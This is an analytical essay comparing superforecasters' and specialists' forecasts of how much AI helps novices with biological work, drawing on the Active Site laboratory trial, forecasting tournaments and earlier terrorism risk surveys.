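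That may help explain the experts' mistake, but superforecasters made it too. They seem to have a wider problem forecasting AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that they had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had.

### Whether the mistake discredits the other forecasts

Someone who was wrong about when AI would reach the threshold could still be right about what would follow. Let E be the epidemic and C be AI reaching the VCT threshold by early 2026. Then:

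P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)

A participant who gave the median answer to both questions, 0.3% for P(E) and 1.5% for P(E | C), could not consistently have put P(C) above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Their low baseline depended on believing that AI probably wouldn't reach the threshold in time. Now that it has, they should drop the 0.3% and start from the 1.5%, because on this view their mistake about timing doesn't undermine the conditional forecast.

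The two forecasts also draw on different knowledge. Predicting a test score takes familiarity with AI systems, while predicting how a capable model would change the risk of an epidemic takes some idea of how many people want to cause one, where they get stuck and what would stop them. Kahneman and Klein's point about fractionated expertise applies here, since a biosecurity specialist who has never used an LLM might know a great deal about all three.

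But the conditional forecast depends on what participants imagined when they read the condition. Those who thought the threshold was more than five years away may have pictured a model that could do nearly everything a senior virologist does. The model that reached it, o3, answers fewer than half of a set of hard written questions correctly. If participants were picturing something more capable than o3, the 1.5% figure is too high. It could also be too low, because AI reached the threshold about a year before the date in the scenario and has kept improving quickly, so the models of 2028 may be far better than those participants had in mind.

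The influenza scenario gives another reason for caution. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if half of all non-experts could synthesise a live virus, slightly below the 1.5% for a high score on a written test, even though synthesis is a much more direct step towards an attack. The experts may have had a reason, such as thinking that a model with broad virology skill could help with worse viruses than influenza, or they may have multiplied their baseline by four or five for any scenario that sounded alarming.

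People who are good at ordinary forecasts also may not be good at conditional ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats this as an open problem even for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Conditional forecasts are hard to check because they can only be scored if the condition comes true, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

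The missed date is therefore a strong reason to ignore both groups' timelines and a weaker reason to doubt their conditional forecasts. Because both groups missed it, the mistake is no reason to trust one group over the other. Readers can reasonably conclude from the survey that specialists expect expert-level advice to raise the risk several-fold, without putting much weight on the exact multiple.

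### The 2022 tournament

The same institute had found much larger differences three years earlier. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them experts on biological risk. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the medians for each group:

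| Forecast | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Laboratory escapes killing more than 1,000 people by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
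| Bioweapon attacks killing more than 1,000 people by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

The last three rows give expected numbers of events, and the attack figures combine attacks by states and by others. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

For engineered pathogens, the experts' median risk estimate is about four times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and a hundred times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. That chance is about one in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. Most of the gap on extinction is therefore about how far the worst disasters would go, and laboratory or counterterrorism experience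 provides little evidence about that.

The order reverses for the kind of event that the 2025 survey asked about, with experts giving lower estimates than superforecasters. The median expert expected no bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19 attacks. The experts' estimate is hard to reconcile with the 3% chance they gave that an engineered pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts were thinking of a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. The experts may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

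Discussion did not bring the groups' extinction estimates closer together. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters had cut their estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens by a factor of ten, while the experts had raised theirs slightly. Dropout does not explain these changes, because they also appear among participants who answered both times.

The 14 experts included eight graduate students and four policy researchers. Six worked on health security, and only one each on synthetic biology and bioengineering. Only seven completed the final survey, which supplied the figures for catastrophe and extinction. The institute had found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and it agreed, in reply to a reader, that they were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference would be. The hundredfold gap may therefore be due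 more to the inclusion of people already worried about extinction than to biologists' knowledge.

### The 2026 panel on AI harm and cybercrime

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public at regular intervals. Its experts specialize in AI rather than biosecurity or cybersecurity. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers the panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. For one question, panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

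On this question, the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the domain experts. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. But the question is only partly about uplift. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and they ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents.

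No study seems to have covered cyberattacks the way the 2025 survey covered biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of AI models' forecasts on topics including biological and cyber risk, listed only the biorisk paper as related research when it launched in September. The nearest substitute is the panel's forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. These losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

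The 52% difference between the two scenarios is the experts' estimate of what faster AI progress would add to losses. It is not quite uplift, because faster progress would also help defenders and change how much there is to steal. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The median forecasts imply slower growth until 2031, even with rapid AI progress: about 14% a year in the slow scenario and 22% in the rapid one. If losses kept growing at the recent rate, they would reach about $87 billion. The experts allowed for this, giving a one in four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario. Their reasoning might be sound, since few trends last, but the same habit of expecting a slowdown would also have produced the missed VCT date.

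### Whether groups or individuals differ more

Choosing which group to defer to matters only if the groups differ. In the 2025 survey, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. On the 2026 harm question, the two groups differed by eight percentage points. The gap was large enough for the choice of group to change the answer completely only on the tournament's questions about extreme outcomes.

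Individuals with the same kind of expertise can differ far more than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the AI experts' forecast of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei's estimate is higher even though extinction is a much worse outcome than the catastrophe the panel considered, and he knows AI systems as well as almost anyone on the panel. An official who trusts people who understand AI would still have to choose among them.

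The published charts from the 2025 biorisk survey don't show how far its members disagreed. They give a 95% confidence interval around each median, which measures how precisely the answers of 46 people estimate the middle of expert opinion. That interval can be narrow even when individual answers are far apart. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports a smaller exercise that gives some indication of the disagreement. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the same risk estimate, and the two groups had similar medians, with wide uncertainty around all of them.

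The best measurement of disagreement comes from the AI panel's earlier rounds. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) divided the variation in experts' forecasts into disagreement between experts and the uncertainty each expert expressed, and found that each accounted for about half. Suppose two experts forecast next year's best score on some test. One centres the forecast on 60 and the other on 80, and each has a standard deviation of 10. The variance between their central forecasts is 100, and so is the variance within each forecast, which gives a total variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14. Finding out which expert to believe would reduce the standard deviation to 10, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

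These proportions describe AI experts answering questions about AI, and might be different for virologists answering questions about epidemics. Still, if groups have similar medians and their members disagree widely, finding the accurate individuals helps more than picking the right profession. People may also disagree partly because they have seen different evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, biorisk forecasts moved closer together after participants had seen the Active Site trial's results and one another's forecasts.

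Some of the apparent disagreement between panels arises because they were asked different questions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms could each count as one. The panel's figure was only 2%, but its forecasters were considering the death of a tenth of humanity, so someone could consistently hold both views.

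### Why surveys can't settle who is right

Superforecasters learn about biological weapons largely from specialists, so their agreement with experts is not independent confirmation. Both groups can be wrong together, as they were when they predicted that the VCT threshold was years away.

Surveys are better at showing what a profession believes and will tolerate than whether its beliefs are accurate. Most of the national security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept. This finding helps predict which policies they would support, but it is a good argument for those policies only if their risk estimates are about right.

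The institute's own researchers are cautious about the tournament's forecasts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that nobody knows how to get people to forecast very unlikely events well, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. Williams writes that it is unclear which group deserves more trust, because superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-run questions. Others have used the forecasts anyway, for lack of anything better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against its dangers, calls them "the gold standard" for future biological catastrophes while acknowledging that the two groups disagree substantially.

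Waiting to see which expert is right would take too long. Suppose one expert thinks the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the first is right and 86% if the second is. A decade without one would therefore shift the odds toward the first expert by a factor of only about 1.13.

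## Predictions tested against a laboratory trial

Predictions about a laboratory trial can be checked within months. Before anyone knew the result of the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. All three groups overestimated how much LLMs would help novices. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the furthest off on how many novices would succeed.

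### What the trial measured

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using LLMs so that both groups would start equally familiar with them.

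The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had all the equipment and materials they needed, but no written protocols and no teacher. They also had to work out which of the supplied materials to use. Their tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

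Five of the 76 people with the internet alone completed all three core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with LLMs (5.2%). Two more successes would have put the LLM group ahead. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs either cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

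The results on individual tasks look somewhat better for the LLMs. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 69% of the LLM group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and 18% of the LLM group produced the virus, compared with 12%. The LLM group did slightly worse on cloning, at 16% against 18%. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

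Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks, including a warm-up exercise and a final measurement. The model estimated that LLMs made completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that LLMs helped with the core tasks at all was 78%. This is reasonable evidence that LLMs helped a little, but Hong and colleagues designed the analysis after seeing the trial's results.

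### What each group expected

The institute asked its forecasters what share of novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. Their median answers are below, along with the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 | 8 |
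| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 10 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 20 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 | 21.6 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |

Except for the 0.79, the values in the last two columns are calculated from the other figures and are not findings of either study. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

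The gaps between groups this small could be partly luck. The institute used t-tests, which compare group averages, and none of the differences was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The closest was the difference between the virologists' and everyone else's predictions of the LLM group's success rate, with a p-value of 0.065. For predictions about the internet group, the p-value was 0.179. Between superforecasters and all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 for the LLM group and 0.727 for the internet group. A t-test isn't ideal here, because a few very high guesses can pull a group's average far from its median.

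The institute also ran a bootstrap check. It repeatedly drew new groups at random from the forecasters, allowing the same person to appear more than once, to see whether the medians stayed in the same order. They did in more than 75% of the draws. The institute calls the ordering robust, which seems generous when it may have changed in almost a quarter of them.

The list of the most accurate individuals is stronger evidence that the virologists really did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute scored everyone on 12 questions and identified the top 15, who also gave somewhat lower estimates of outbreak risk than the full sample. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 1.5% chance that 15 of the 77 people included no virologists. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody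 planned the comparison before seeing the list.

The virologists overestimated beginners, which is surprising because people usually cite laboratory experience as a reason to doubt that beginners can do the work. The median virologist thought 30% of them would complete all three core tasks in eight weeks with neither a teacher nor an LLM. The virologists may have been picturing their own students, who can ask for help. They may also have misjudged how quickly the chance of success falls when a person must complete several tasks. A 67% chance on each task gives a 30% chance of completing all three if the tasks are independent. The actual rates in the internet group were 55%, 18% and 12%. Multiplying those gives only about 1%, but more people than that completed all three because those who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others.

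Hong and colleagues made a similar mistake in planning the trial, despite consulting experts and running pilots. A planning assumption isn't quite a forecast, but theirs was further from the result than the superforecasters' medians were. They had also expected growing cells to be hard, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group succeeded. In both groups, more than 80% of participants failed at cloning, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right materials. Experts had therefore misjudged both how many beginners would succeed and which parts of the work would stop them.

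### How the ranking changes with the score

The superforecasters clearly made the best prediction of the internet group's success rate. They predicted 8%, or about six of the 76 people, and five succeeded. If the true rate were 30%, as the median virologist predicted, the chance of five or fewer successes would be about one in two million. But the superforecasters were wrong about the LLM group, in which four of 77 people succeeded. If the true rate were 16%, as they predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes would be only about one in 280.

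The order reverses if forecasters are judged on how many times more likely LLMs made success. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.33, almost exactly the pooled estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply about 2. This is much weaker evidence for the virologists' judgment, because the trial measured the ratio so imprecisely that its interval, 0.69 to 2.35, includes both forecasts.

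The virologists' ratio may also have been low because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI, which left less room for AI to help. Someone who expects 30% to succeed without AI can't expect AI to multiply successes by more than 3.3, whereas someone who expects 8% could expect it to multiply them by 12.

Few virologists may also have believed in a ratio of 1.33. Suppose three virologists predict that LLMs will take the success rate from 10% to 40%, from 30% to 30%, and from 50% to 60%. Their median forecasts are 30% without LLMs and 40% with them, which gives a ratio of 1.33. But their individual ratios are 4, 1 and 1.2, with a median of 1.2. Scoring the groups properly on uplift would require calculating each person's ratio first.

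Someone choosing safeguards may care most about the difference between the two success rates, because the extra harm from AI depends on that difference if the number of attempts and everything else stay the same. The virologists expected LLMs to add 10 percentage points, and the superforecasters expected 8. If the pooled ratio is right, the LLMs added about two points to the internet group's 6.6%, so both groups overestimated the increase by a similar factor, roughly four or five. The experts as a whole expected an increase of 20 points, which suggests that the biosecurity experts expected the most from AI.

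The trial therefore gives officials some reason to trust the superforecasters' estimates over the virologists' on how many novices could do laboratory work without AI. It helps much less in deciding whose estimates of AI's contribution to trust.

Learning the result changed forecasters' views of the wider danger only a little. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters again estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

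This small change makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. The institute also asked people to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. That would be a fivefold uplift, but the median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the uplift multiplied the risk from novices by five and left every other risk unchanged, novices would have accounted for about a third of the original 0.3%. The question also covered laboratory accidents, and helping novices with bad intentions would hardly affect that risk.

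### Why the LLMs helped so little

One explanation is that the LLMs did help and the trial was too small to detect it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if LLMs had doubled a novice's odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if LLMs had tripled them. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

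Another possible explanation is that written advice teaches manual skills poorly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the LLM group rated it above any single LLM. This fits the idea that novices needed to watch someone do the work.

The participants may also have used the LLMs badly. In the LLM group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, and some barely used the models. But heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users, so more use would not obviously have helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

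The novices' falling confidence in LLMs may have been justified. In their reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' LLM conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong in the cloning task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them, which they could work out at a computer. They then had to join the pieces at the bench.

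Of the 77 people in the LLM group, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. Fewer of them knew what to do than it first appeared, so lack of skill explained fewer of the failures. The original analysis recorded that 56 people had asked for the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and four of those chose a method that could not work. That left 29 people with a workable plan, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

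Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at the bench, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more able than the others, who might have failed even with the right materials. On the generous assumption that all 60 had found a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the LLM group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Correcting the plans could therefore have raised the ratio for this task from below 1 to about 1.75. Yet 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so bad plans were not the only barrier.

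Wrong advice from an LLM would not by itself explain why the two groups did about equally well, because the internet group could make mistakes too. Hong and colleagues report that people with LLMs made their first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates, so the LLMs seem to have made novices faster at this step without making them more accurate.

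Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory also saw an LLM give bad advice. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with an LLM succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with an LLM and three without had succeeded. Five people per group is far too few to estimate an effect. The bad advice came in early tests, when a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

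### Who was right about tacit knowledge and benchmarks

Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge is a barrier to novices, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The reanalysis partly supports both views. Anyone who expected little uplift because of tacit knowledge was right about the result, but tacit knowledge explains only part of it. A forecaster's score doesn't depend on whether their reasoning was sound, but their next forecast does depend on that reasoning, because a better model can correct bad advice about DNA but not a novice's poor manual skill.

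People who relied on benchmarks made a different mistake by overestimating how much of a model's knowledge a novice could get out of it. The trial does not refute their other belief, that good advice would help. By the time the trial began, an LLM had outscored most of the virologists who took the VCT, so it was natural to infer that novices with such a model would do well. But the experts who write benchmark questions know which details matter. A novice may leave out the detail that would have led to a good answer, and may be unable to tell when the answer is bad.

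Rodriguez and colleagues have some stake in the answer, because one of them, Nelly Mak, also co-wrote the article by Jia and colleagues, which argued nine days earlier that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier. But the counts by Rodriguez and colleagues come from notebooks, so someone who disagrees could check them. The counts cover only the cloning task, and virus production was about as hard for the LLM group. For the trial as a whole, nobody yet knows how much of the failure was due to advice and how much to skill.

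### Large gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* came out in the same month as the laboratory trial and found that LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the two studies as the most rigorous attempts so far to base the debate about AI and biosecurity on empirical evidence.

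The computer-based study covered eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The LLM group did better on seven of the eight. On the VCT it averaged 28%, compared with 5% for people with the internet alone and 22% for experts. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score was 0.78 with LLMs and 0.17 without.

These results come from few people relative to the number of problems. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding problems, usually one each. The large effect is unlikely to be pure chance, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. But ten people are too few to show how much novices differ from one another.

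The study also compared LLM-assisted novices with LLMs working alone. On a test of molecular biology, the field that includes cloning, the assisted novices scored 25%, experts 33% and the LLM alone 49%. The novices thus got only about half the model's score, and this was the only test with an expert comparison on which experts beat them. They were also overconfident, averaging about 45% accuracy when they said they were 100% sure. In a laboratory, such overconfidence can lead to days of work with the wrong materials rather than just a wrong answer.

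The VCT and the laboratory trial gave different results partly because the internet was more helpful in the trial. The VCT leaves out questions that a web search can answer, so people with only the web were bound to do badly on it. The laboratory tasks were standard procedures, and plenty of written instructions and videos for them were online. A model that gives equally good advice in both settings will therefore show less uplift in the laboratory.

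The one set of problems on which LLMs did not help is consistent with this. For those problems, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that described the method, and the internet group scored slightly higher than the LLM group, at 0.58 against 0.53. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the LLMs' advantage. This is weak evidence, however, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions for those problems.

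Someone who forecast large gains on computer-based tasks and small gains in the laboratory would have been right about both, so neither study shows that people who predicted the other's result were wrong. The mistake was to treat gains in one setting as a measure of gains in the other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* leaves open whether its gains would carry over to a physical laboratory.

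### Applying the result to 2026 models

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope much better with poorly written questions. This improvement is consistent with other research. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on newer models. By September 2026, 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that had largely disappeared were capability failures, such as inventing citations. Recommending the wrong DNA is also a capability failure. But Queen and Zou did not test people using models in a laboratory, where a beginner's clumsiness may last longer than the models' mistakes.

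AI advice has improved but is not yet reliable. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether frontier models could plan a complete cloning experiment, and found that they could do many of the individual operations but did not reliably combine them into a plan that would work. The failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only somebody who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistakes. This result does not contradict Rodriguez and colleagues, because choosing the right DNA pieces is only part of a complete plan, but it does mean that a novice with a 2026 model could still follow a confidently worded plan that fails.

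The internet group's result will also stay useful for longer than the AI group's, because newer models don't change what novices can do with the internet alone. In a post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti counts this baseline as one of the trial's main contributions because experts had disagreed so much about it. Righetti helped to run the trial. Five of the 76 people in the group succeeded, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 15%, which excludes the 30% that the median virologist expected. Officials can now use this measurement for novices in a well-equipped laboratory instead of choosing which expert to believe. It doesn't cover people who would have to set up a laboratory or buy the materials themselves.

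The superforecasters' clearest success was therefore in predicting the trial finding that will stay valid longest. Everyone, including the superforecasters, overestimated in mid-2025 how much LLMs add, and this effect changes with every generation of models. That record gives little reason to trust the superforecasters' estimates for 2026 models. Despite the virologists' poor forecasts, people who do laboratory work are needed to judge whether a new model's advice is correct, because they can see errors in a plan that a generalist would miss.

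One trial is also a very short track record. Suppose the group that is better at predicting laboratory trials comes out ahead in 70% of them. If an official starts with even odds on whether superforecasters or virologists are the better group, one win by the superforecasters moves the odds to 7 to 3 in their favor. A second win moves them to 49 to 9, or more than 5 to 1. The 12 questions used to score forecasters don't count as 12 trials, because anyone who expected novices to struggle would probably have done well on most of them.

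Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the 2025 trial for its evidence about laboratory work. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the study, and Righetti recommends running such trials every six months. He puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million but thinks finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people had to work on that trial for more than a year.

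The Forecasting Research Institute has collected predictions for a repeat of the trial. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with LLMs to complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters may have given the 2025 result too much weight, since they made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often participants had used the wrong DNA. Forecasters had earlier been wrong to expect similarly slow progress on the VCT.

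A repeat trial of the same size could distinguish a 7% success rate from 25%, but not 6% from 7.5%, because chance alone would typically shift the result by about three percentage points. If the internet group's success rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. Comparing the groups step by step would require fewer people and better separate the rival explanations. If bad advice was the main problem in 2025, many more people with 2026 models should choose the right DNA and complete the cloning task. If the main problem was manual skill, more of them should choose the right DNA but then fail at the bench.

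## Track records on forecasts that have resolved

One laboratory trial is weak evidence about whom to trust, but longer track records exist. Researchers have scored forecasts by political experts, forecasters and people who work with AI on questions about politics, terrorist attacks and AI progress. Almost none of those questions were about uplift itself, so how much weight the scores deserve depends on which part of an uplift estimate the questions resemble.

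### Political experts

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known test of policy expertise. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Typically, they gave the chances that something would stay about the same, go up or go down. On average the experts did little better, if at all, than someone who gave each outcome a one in three chance, and they did worse than formulas that assumed recent trends would continue. They were hardly more accurate about their own specialties than about other subjects.

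Tetlock's experts did forecast better than undergraduates who had read only short briefings, so knowledge helped up to a point. Beyond that point, how people reasoned mattered more than what they had studied. Tetlock called the better forecasters foxes, because they drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, and the worse ones hedgehogs, because they explained most things with one big theory. An official could listen for this difference in a meeting, but it is a tendency across hundreds of people and only weakly predicts how well any one of them will forecast.

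### Twenty years of forecasts about terrorism

Specialists in weapons of mass destruction forecast much rarer events than Tetlock's experts did. In late 2004 and early 2005, Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, polled 132 of them for the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, which he chaired. The 85 who replied included two former US defense secretaries, a former CIA director and several weapons inspectors. They gave these probabilities:

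| Attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The biological and chemical questions were about a major terrorist attack with numerous deaths, and the radiological question was about a dirty bomb affecting a large part of a city. Individual answers covered almost the whole scale. Three experts put the ten-year risk of a biological attack below 4%, and four put it at 97% or more.

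None of these attacks happened. In December 2009 the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) wrote that, for the five-year estimates to be valid, 2010 "will be a very gruesome year". Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) later reanalysed the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and called the experts' predictive ability poor. That is fair to the experts who were nearly certain of an attack, but too harsh on the median expert, who gave a biological attack a 10% chance in five years. Events with a 10% chance usually don't happen, so the lack of an attack doesn't show that this estimate was wrong.

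The four types of attack together are a better test. Lugar suggested that the combined risk over ten years was as high as 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of no attack. A sceptic who put the combined risk at 10% would have given that outcome a 90% chance. The decade passed without an attack, which is modest evidence for the sceptic, whose estimate made that outcome three times as likely as Lugar's did. In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues updated the experts' estimates of the risk of nuclear attack to account for the absence of one, and the average ten-year estimate fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

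A simple calculation shows what the experts' knowledge added. Nobody is known to have killed large numbers of people in a biological terrorist attack between 1970 and 2004. (The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five.) Suppose someone knew only that 35 years had passed without such an attack, and began with no idea how likely one was in any given year. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for this situation, gives the chance of another ten years without one:

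(35 + 1) / (35 + 10 + 1) = 78%

The chance of an attack is then 22%, close to the median expert's 20% and well below the experts' average of 32.6%. The rule probably overstates the danger, because it starts by treating a yearly risk of 90% as just as plausible as one of 1%. Biological attacks of any size are rare. CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022) counts 38 among more than 200,000 terrorist events from 1970 to 2019. So half the experts gave answers that someone with no specialist knowledge could have matched or beaten.

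Many of the answers may not have been real estimates. Booker and colleagues found about three times as many answers between 50% and 59% as in the ranges on either side, and suspected that many people had simply written 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. The type of attack and the length of the period together explained only about 8% of the variation in the answers. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts, but the published results don't link answers to people, so nobody can tell whether the diplomats, scientists or intelligence officials did best.

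The sample also leaned towards people who worried about the spread of weapons. Lugar had chosen people whose opinions he valued, and he wanted to draw attention to the problem. Of those who answered a question about spending, 79% thought their country spent too little on prevention and none thought it spent too much. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but of 115 dated documents that cited it up to mid-2023, Booker and colleagues found only 14 that criticised its methods or results.

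Lugar asked how likely an attack was, and a good answer accounts for what governments will probably do to prevent one. Precautions may well have reduced the risk. But even if warnings like the experts' led governments to secure dangerous materials and so prevented attacks, that would excuse the forecasts only if governments did more than the experts expected.

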